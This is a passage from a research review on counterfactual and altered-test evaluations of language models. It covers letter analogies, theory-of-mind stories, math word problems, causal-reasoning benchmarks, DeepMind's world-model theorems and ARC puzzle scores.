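The longest argument about altered tests concerns letter puzzles like the one in which abc changes to abd. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change:

- adding the next letter
- replacing the last letter with its successor
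- replacing the first letter with its predecessor
- removing a repeated letter
- repairing a broken sequence
- sorting letters into order

Harder versions also required the solver to apply the change to doubled letters, a reversed string or numbers. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles.

GPT-3 and the students also tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies. The researchers saw this as a sign that GPT-3 might reason by analogy in a humanlike way without having been trained on such puzzles. Hodel and West offered another explanation. The internet may contain fewer solutions to puzzles that people find hard, so a model that relied on solutions found there would fail on the same puzzles as people.

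To test whether GPT-3 depended on familiar material, Hodel and West put the alphabet in a random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and printed it above each puzzle. In some puzzles, they also changed a letter by two places instead of one. In their alphabet, x y l k might become x y l b, because b comes two places after k. The solver must then turn t n j r into t n j a.

With both alterations, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before at removing repeated letters and sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging the given letters. The accuracy of 121 students at the University of Washington stayed high, contrary to Webb's prediction. Hodel and West had shown Webb GPT-3's failures before testing any people, and Webb expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too. Moving two places lowered GPT-3's accuracy even in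 the ordinary alphabet, so the strange alphabet cannot explain the whole decline.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets of each kind, and wrote some puzzles in invented alphabets of symbols. They gave the puzzles to three models and to 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well however many letters had moved, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worse still with symbols. GPT-4 nearly always answered correctly when asked only which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet.

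Lewis and Mitchell also examined samples of the answers they had marked wrong, because some wrong answers, such as ijd for ijk, still follow a sensible rule. About 39% of people's errors followed such a rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Marking reasonable but unexpected answers as wrong therefore does not account for most of the models' low scores.

Their follow-up study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), went beyond the alphabet. One of its tasks was a grid of numbers in three rows and three columns, with one number missing. The solver works out the pattern in the rows and columns and fills the gap. In Webb and colleagues' version the gap is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell put it in random positions, or replaced the digits with symbols:

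| Solver | Original grids (%) | Gap in a random position (%) | Symbols in place of digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

The models handled the unfamiliar symbols well, so they probably weren't recalling particular grids. But they did much worse when the gap wasn't at the end. A model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, which is what it was trained to do, but to fill one elsewhere it has to use numbers on both sides. GPT-4 probably understood the format, since it found the gap in all nine possible positions in a simple check.

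The follow-up also included harder letter puzzles, which show a limit of the method. When a puzzle combined three complications, such as a reversed string with doubled letters, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 about 20%. Both did about as badly with ordinary alphabets as with altered ones. If the original test is too hard, scores have little room to fall, so a small drop is weak evidence of whether a solver has a general procedure.

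### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied to the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. People who know the ordinary alphabet can step through it easily. In a scrambled one, the solver must find each letter's place in a list, and language models of that period were poor at counting items. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, though the distance was never more than two places.

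They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to convert the letters into their positions in the list, and its accuracy was about the human level, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4. When the researchers told it not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so using code caused the improvement. Telling ordinary GPT-4 to reason step by step helped a little, but it still scored well below people.

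This experiment meets the standard for blaming a failure on an incidental demand. Finding a letter's position is a separate task from working out what changed between two strings, and removing the first task raised the score. The experiment also shows that GPT-4 could handle the analogies in a new alphabet. However, the model and its harness share the credit, since the model could not reliably find the positions by itself. The code also turned strange letters into familiar numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this but point out that people often solve an unfamiliar problem by restating it as one they know.

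The counting explanation fits puzzles that move two places better than puzzles that move one, because GPT-4 could nearly always name a letter's neighbours in Lewis and Mitchell's check. But the model may have been unable to do this while also working out the rule, since the format required an immediate answer. Counting letters also does not explain why the grid scores fell when the gap moved.

The critics showed that GPT-3's success with the ordinary alphabet did not extend to small changes that people handled easily, so the original scores were poor evidence of a general capacity in the model alone. Webb and colleagues showed that failure on the altered puzzles did not prove that GPT-4 lacked the ability to reason by analogy. None of these experiments shows whether a model that succeeds works out analogies the way people do.

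### False beliefs and transparent bags

False-belief tests led to a similar argument. The forty new tasks on which GPT-4 matched six-year-olds come from *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. "Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Each task consisted of a story in which a character holds a false belief, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass, so one that always said the character was mistaken would score zero. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks.

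Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed other details. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label, and the model must say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered chocolate. It gave the same answer in a version where Sam could not read. Its original success therefore depended a good deal on the usual form of the story. Kosinski's matched stories rule out some shortcuts, but a different alteration might expose others.

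In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several tests. On standard false-belief stories, people and models both made almost no mistakes. The models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but people also failed about half of them. Some of these alterations may therefore be harder or more confusing than they look, and a model's failure on them is weaker evidence that it lacks understanding than it would be if people had passed.

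The same study used altered versions of a test to correct two misleading scores. The test describes a social blunder, such as insulting a friend's new curtains, and asks whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful. GPT-4 did poorly because it often said that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered well. Llama 2, a model from Meta, had done better than GPT-4 on the original test. But when the researchers changed the story to imply that the speaker did know, Llama 2 still tended to say that the speaker didn't, so its high score came largely from a bias that happened to match the right answers.

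Researchers disagree about what models can infer about characters in stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, attributes part of this disagreement to the lack of an agreed standard. Some researchers ask whether a model's answers match people's, while others ask whether its computations do. Better test stories can help answer the first question, but answering the second requires evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

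### New numbers in old problems

Mathematics problems are easy to alter in large numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built *GSM-Symbolic* from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated new versions by changing names and numbers. As Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemoReason*, this keeps the structure of each problem while making its remembered answer useless. (Newly written test sets such as GSM1k use entirely new problems instead.)

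Many models scored differently on different versions of the same problems, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. A procedure that depended only on a problem's structure would do equally well whatever the people in the problem were called. It might still do worse with new numbers if they made the arithmetic harder, so the smaller losses from changed names are easier to interpret.

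The researchers also added sentences that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. The altered version mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Added sentences of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 65%. School problems seldom include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model could do well on them by finding a use for every number. But the extra sentence also requires the model to decide which information matters, which the original problem did not test. The result shows that some models lacked this skill, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could do the original kind of reasoning.

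### When the altered version is harder

A score can drop because the system relied on the usual assumption or because the altered version is harder for any solver. Both explanations are possible even in the base-9 example. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same quantity sometimes needs more digits in base 9 than in base 10, and that base 11 has an eleventh digit symbol. In the music task, a model might recall a melody in its usual key and then shift each note into the new one, an extra step that musicians often take too.

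Human controls help to separate the two causes. If people lose as much accuracy as the model, the variant may simply be harder. One rough measure subtracts the human drop from the model's drop:

extra drop = (model's original score − its altered score) − (people's original score − their altered score)

When the gap moved, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, a drop of 33.3 percentage points, while people's score rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. The difference between the two changes is 38.9 points. Since people did not find the altered version harder, general difficulty is a poor explanation of GPT-4's drop.

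The calculation assumes that a change which is easy for people is also easy for a machine, apart from its unfamiliarity. The counting experiment shows that this can be false. Students could work with a scrambled alphabet, but GPT-4 needed code to do so. Researchers therefore also need to test the extra steps that a variant requires, and remove those steps where they can. A comprehension check helps but is not enough, because a model may know which letter comes next and still lose its place when it has to use that knowledge several times.

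A paired design reduces the problem by changing as little as possible. Tighidet and colleagues took the opening sections of 100 well-known Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document, replacing people, places, companies, dates and quantities with invented ones of the same type. The replacements had to keep each document coherent. For example, if an article said that of fourteen casualties, nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates stayed in order, and quantities stayed close enough to the originals to be plausible. Because the researchers compared each question with its own ten counterparts, the difference in results could not come from one set of questions being harder. That was possible in an earlier test, which used separate sets of real and fictitious questions.

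All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, so its error rate almost doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points.

When the models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their answers matched the original facts, so few of these errors came from ignoring the new documents and giving the real-world answers. Accuracy was lower when the researchers replaced about half of the details than when they replaced all of them. A half-changed document may make false statements about real people and places, and the conflict with what a model has learned about them seems to cause additional errors.

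GPT-OSS-120B also lost 7.8 percentage points on questions where the document stated the answer directly and the fictitious version changed it, almost the same as the 8.0 it lost on reasoning questions. Much of its loss may therefore come from difficulty finding unfamiliar details in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on the direct questions, which could be chance, and 7.8 on the reasoning questions, so difficulty finding facts explains less of its loss. People might also read a little less accurately when every name is invented, and a human comparison would show how much. MemoReason therefore shows more firmly that familiar content helps these models than that their reasoning itself depends on it.

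### Whether the gaps persist

Most of the largest drops described above come from models that are now obsolete. On the scrambled alphabet, the best recent models have largely overcome the problem. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 of Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles to each of five models:

| Model | Changes of one place (%) | Changes of two places (%) |
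|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in Webb and colleagues' experiment scored 51.5% on the puzzles with changes of two places. GPT-5.4 scored far higher, and even at its lowest reasoning effort it scored 89.3% on the one-place puzzles. It is therefore hard to maintain that language models in general cannot solve these analogies in a new alphabet, but not all of them can. With changes of two places, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the broken sequences and GLM-5.3 only 7%.

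Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so the scores do not measure how much accuracy each model lost because of the scrambling. GLM-5.3, for example, might be poor at all letter puzzles. The puzzles also use a single scrambled alphabet and a published design, and recent models' training data may include similar material. GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that it can solve this kind of puzzle, but new alphabets and combinations of changes would test that ability better.

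Results in mathematics are more uneven. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models with publicly available weights fell to zero on certain distortions of the text or encodings that the solver must read visually. All the models coped fairly well when the wording changed but the layout stayed normal, so much of the weakness seems to come from difficulty reading the altered problems. A model that cannot decode a problem might still be able to solve it if it could read it, so the 52% drop does not mean that half of Claude's mathematical ability depends on familiar wording.

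Training models to reason does not reliably close the gap between real and fictitious documents. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the small model OLMo-3, one trained to write out its reasoning and one not. The reasoning version was 15.0 percentage points more accurate on the reasoning questions about real documents but only 12.6 points more accurate on the fictitious ones, so its gap was larger. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more reasoning effort did not remove its gap either, which was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

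Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found a related problem in how researchers measure such training. They used reinforcement learning to train one small model on a mathematics benchmark's practice problems and another on its test problems. Both scored 74.0% on the test, so their scores could not have come mainly from remembering the test problems. Yet models trained this way still struggled when the researchers changed the assumptions behind the problems.

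## Questions about what would have happened

Someone who understands why a plant grew well can usually say how it would have grown without fertiliser. Some philosophers tie understanding to the ability to answer such questions, called causal counterfactuals, and researchers have tested language models on them.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Association, the lowest level, concerns what to expect after observing something. It is written P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that X has the value x. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets X to x, written P(Y | do(X = x)). Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern how a case that has already turned out one way would have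 turned out if something had been different.

Suppose that a plant's growth in centimetres, Y, depends on the number of doses of fertiliser, X, and on everything else that affects the plant, such as soil and light, U. The equation is Y = 2X + U. One plant received one dose and grew 5 cm. To find out how much it would have grown without any, Pearl's method takes three steps, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also describes:

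- Abduction uses what happened to work out the background conditions. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U is 3.
- Action changes the one thing in question, here by setting X to 0, and leaves the rest alone.
- Prediction works out the result, 2 × 0 + 3, so the plant would have grown 3 cm.

The other two levels can give different answers. Suppose U averages 2 cm across the garden, but the gardener gave fertiliser mainly to plants in poor soil, so U averages 4 cm among the plants that got none.

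| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How much do the plants without fertiliser grow on average? | 4 cm |
| Intervention | How much would plants grow on average if nobody fertilised any of them? | 2 cm |
| Counterfactual | How much would this plant have grown without its dose? | 3 cm |

Without abduction, a system might describe a plausible unfertilised plant, but not how this particular plant would have grown without fertiliser. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls such an answer "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

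In this equation, every plant would be 2 cm shorter with no dose than with one, so the average effect is also the effect on each plant. Often the two differ. A drug that helps some patients and harms an equal number to the same degree has no average effect, but a patient it harmed would have been better off without it. Even a perfect experiment that measures average effects cannot identify that patient, so working out what would have happened to a particular patient requires knowing how the drug works.

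### The causal parrots argument

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) tested language models on causal discovery, counterfactual reasoning and the causes of particular events, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. The models reached the best accuracy then known on some causal benchmarks, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that researchers disagree about whether this was real causal reasoning.

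In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that models succeed at causal tasks only when their training text states causal facts in suitable patterns they can learn, and so recite causal knowledge as parrots recite words. For example, a model that has read many times that air gets colder with altitude can report this without ever examining a measurement. In the paper's experiments, the models were weak even at reciting causal knowledge.

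*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and claims that any system trained only on observations is provably limited to association. The mathematics is sound, since different causal structures can produce the same observations. But the proof applies only to a system that has no other causal knowledge. Text contains reports of experiments and textbooks on causal inference, and a test question can state the causal structure. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a language model answering questions at the higher levels.

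People also learn most causal facts from others, so learning them from text is not a defect in itself. The parrots argument matters more if models can only repeat those facts and cannot apply them to a new case. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports a test of whether models classify causal statements from older, probably familiar text better than statements from newer text, as they should if they rely on remembered sentences. The models tested did not, and the weakest performed close to chance on both. This is evidence against word-for-word recall in those models, but near-chance performance is not evidence of reasoning.

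### Questions with nothing to repeat

A better test uses variables that a model cannot have read about. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions of this kind. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the solver must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, C must be an effect of both. If C had caused them both, or if A had affected B through C, A and B would normally correlate too.

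About 85% of the claims in Corr2Cause are invalid, so a model could get 85% right by rejecting everything. Researchers therefore report the F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) summarises the original results, in which GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. A version of GPT-3 trained on Corr2Cause items scored 86, but only 47 when the researchers renamed the variables, so it had mostly learned shortcuts.

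Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested models trained to reason, without further training on the items. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when given an outline of a standard algorithm for finding causes, and 84 when given the algorithm in four stages. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had used a similar method with five other models, whose gains held after renaming. The models could not have reached these scores by repeating facts about the world. But because the researchers chose the algorithm, the results show that the models can carry out a causal method, not that they would have chosen the right one.

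Corr2Cause has no questions like the one about the plant, but CLadder, another benchmark by Jin and colleagues, covers all three levels with about 10,000 questions (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Each question tells a short story, states what affects what, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or no. A program calculates the correct answer. Some stories use nonsense words, and in others the causal relations contradict common sense.

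Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right, GPT-4 71.0% and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned on, 94.7%. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the original stories with nonsense words (94.1%) and on those that contradict common sense (95.2%). A model that only repeated familiar causal facts would have done badly on both.

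Smaller models depend more on familiar names. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the names in CLadder questions with placeholders, and the accuracy of five small models fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points on interventions and 2.7 on counterfactuals. The models had started only a few points above chance on counterfactuals, so the smaller drop is not a sign of better counterfactual reasoning. *Vernier* (2026) cautions that even a model that loses no accuracy may not understand causes, because it could be using a shortcut that doesn't involve names.

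### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues found many such shortcuts. Some questions give the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. A solver can nearly always answer by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Another type is about collider bias, a misleading correlation that appears when one looks only at cases with a shared effect. The correct answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" if the question is whether it doesn't.

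The researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It reached 86.8% on questions it had not seen:

| Type of question | Random forest (%) | GPT-5.5 without reasoning (%) | GPT-5.5 with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
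| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Direct effect, ignoring other routes | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Whether a particular event would have happened | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

An overall score in the eighties is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues think the best models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The table supports this less well than the overall scores do. The classifier did no better than chance on questions about whether a particular event would have happened, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% of them right. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 69.7% of the collider-bias questions right, although knowing the pattern is enough to answer them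 all correctly.

A language model could still have learned subtler patterns than the classifier did. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on 16,000 CLadder questions and above 94% afterward. But questions about whether a particular event would have happened make up only a tenth of the set, so a model could reach 94% overall while guessing on them.

Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a causal calculation requires. Without the background and the statement of what affects what, five leading models' scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This may mean only that many of the questions are easy to answer without that statement. If so, those questions cannot show whether a model would use the statement when the answer depended on it. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.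 Common sense may account for part of this, since a person would also make a good guess on a question about smoking and lung disease without the numbers.

GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question with different variable names. This result is harder to explain away because neither change would affect a method based on the probabilities.

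### Other counterfactual tests

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names. In one, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog leads through several more steps to Wrox. The solver must say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk leads to Wrox. One model's written answer relied on the mistaken assumption that without Druk, nothing later in the chain would occur.

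Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions. GPT-4o scored 52.8%, barely better than guessing, but 89.4% when the prompt set out the steps of abduction, action and prediction and included solved examples. The later models that Clarke and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2% when asked for a one-word answer. Those with reasoning turned on could work through the problem before answering, so the short format probably doesn't explain their low scores. The solved examples may have helped GPT-4o by clarifying the test's conventions, such as the rule that an event happens only if its stated causes produce it. Success on CLadder did not transfer to these questions, and GPT-4o's result shows that a chance score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability.

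Philosophers use another kind of puzzle, in which a cause makes no difference to whether its effect occurs. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which C produces E and also blocks a backup process that A would have started. If C had not occurred, A would have produced E instead, but C is still the cause of E. A solver who always checks for a cause by asking whether the effect would have happened without it will fail to identify C as the cause. On 25 such puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave 14 fully correct answers, DeepSeek-R1 gave 10, and o3-mini gave 2. The test was small and the prompt told the models not to state their reasoning, so the ranking is less informative than the puzzles themselves.

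Many everyday counterfactuals have no single correct answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded answers on whether they stated each causal link clearly and covered the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5 did best of six models, scoring 64.6 out of 100. This score rates the explanations and is not a percentage of correct answers. The causal-link part measures whether the text supports each link, not whether the link is true, so a coherent but false story could do well on it.

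### Two theorems about capable agents

These tests examine what a system can say about causes, while two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind concern how well a system acts. Both show that if an agent does well enough across a wide enough range of situations, an outsider could work out a model of its environment from its choices alone.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and its environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent must then choose well without practice. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

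The theorem measures performance by regret, the best achievable expected payoff minus the agent's own. If the agent has zero regret after every such change to every variable, and after every random mixture of changes, its choices reveal the full causal structure of everything that influences the payoff. If its regret is never more than a small amount δ, its choices reveal an approximate structure, which may lack weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect the payoff. A few very finely balanced environments are exceptions.

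The proof uses the point at which an agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might win a prize for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on. An experimenter announces that she will turn the lamp off with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. As p rises, a perfect agent changes its guess from "on" to "off" when the two are equally likely. If this happens at p = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375) × q = 0.5, where q is the usual chance that the lamp is on, so q is 0.8. The experimenter can then fix the position of a wall switch and repeat the procedure. If q changes, the wall switch affects the lamp.

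Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that acts many times in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the chances of each action's results never change. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An outsider can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

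√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action works half the time and the agent achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.035 when n is 501.

This proof also uses the point at which a choice switches. Suppose a robot must try a stiff door 100 times and can choose either the goal that the door opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If it switches when r reaches 70, the door opens on about 70% of attempts. A less reliable robot gives a range instead of an exact switching point.

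An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. It can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that action is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything in their environment.

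### Why benchmark scores do not meet the conditions

The theorems require good performance after every change, or on every goal, in a specified set. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions, and it can hide whole areas of failure, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.5% on CLadder hid its trouble with collider bias. Richens and colleagues found that good average performance can sometimes be enough. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from agents that failed completely at some goals but performed well on average on long goals. They could do this because they knew the environment and could set the agents any goals. A benchmark usually draws its questions from many unrelated situations and does not vary any of them until the system's choice changes.

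Many causal benchmarks also give the system the causal model that the theorems are meant to show it has learned. CLadder's questions state which variables affect which others, so a correct answer shows at most that a system can use a causal model, not that it has learned one from experience. A test closer to the theorems would place an agent in an unfamiliar environment, change that environment in many ways and compare the agent's choices with the best available ones.

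Even an agent that met all the conditions might not be able to answer the question about the plant. Richens and Everitt's result reaches Pearl's second level, which means the agent's choices are enough to answer every question about interventions on the relevant variables. Two mechanisms can imply the same answers to all of those questions but different answers about what would have happened to one particular plant. The model in the later theorem contains even less causal information, because it may not show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

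### Whether such a model amounts to understanding

Richens and Everitt write that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model. An agent that met their conditions would already understand its environment in the working sense of the word, because the theorem assumes that it acts well after every change. The theorem also implies that no set of shortcuts that left out the causal structure could produce this success. For such an agent, it would be safe to infer a general capacity from performance.

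Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Cyclists' movements contain much information about balance that most cyclists could not state. Similarly, an agent might act well but be unable to explain its environment or answer questions about it.

A lookup table like Block's could list the best action for every goal and every possible history of some small environment. It would meet the later theorem's conditions perfectly, so its entries would contain a world model, even though the machine using it only looks things up. Anyone who agrees with Block that such a machine has no intelligence would have to look inside a system for evidence that it represents causal relations and uses them to decide.

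## Abstraction puzzles and the rules behind correct answers

Memorised answers and shortcuts work best on tests whose questions resemble earlier ones. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, is an attempt to write questions that nobody can prepare for. AI systems now solve nearly all the puzzles in its first two versions, and some researchers have begun checking whether the systems find the rules the designers intended.

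### Intelligence as efficient learning

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill, either by building in the solution or by supplying enough practice. A chess program can beat every living person and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he used four terms to make this precise:

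- The scope is the range of tasks on which the system must acquire skill.
- Priors are the relevant information that the system has before it starts learning a task.
- Experience is the relevant information that it takes in while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covered.

Without the weights and averages in his full formula, each task in the scope contributes

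skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If the first needs experience of 0.2, its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. If the second needs experience of 2.9, its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 2.9), or 0.2. The first is ten times as efficient, although both reach the same skill.

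These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones exactly, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce something, and no general method can find that length. ARC instead tries to keep priors and experience small and similar for every solver. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as objects, simple arithmetic and basic spatial relations, which children usually have before the age of four. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. An ARC score measures only skill, but it supports a conclusion about intelligence in Chollet's sense if the solver started with little relevant knowledge and practice.

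### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows two or more demonstrations, usually three. Each pairs an input grid with the output grid that results from changing it. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver compares the grids in each pair, looks for one rule that explains all the changes, and applies it to a new input. The solver must produce the complete output grid, including its dimensions, and one wrong cell makes the answer incorrect. ARC's official scoring allows two attempts.

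*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the same format. Each input contains several coloured shapes at different heights, and the output is the same but without the highest and lowest shapes. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." That rule applies to any number of shapes, whatever their size or colour.

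Models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The digits are only labels, so it should make no difference that yellow is 4 and red is 2.

### Scores on the first two versions

Chollet later renamed the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1, and in 2025 he and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation runs yearly competitions in which entries must work without internet access and on limited hardware. It also tests commercial models, which have no such limits. The main scores come from Beger and colleagues, Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize (2025), ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

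| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best competition entry | about 54 | – |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, high effort | 88 | – |
| November 2025 | Winning competition entry | – | 24.03 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| December 2026 | Winning competition entry | – | 91.25 |

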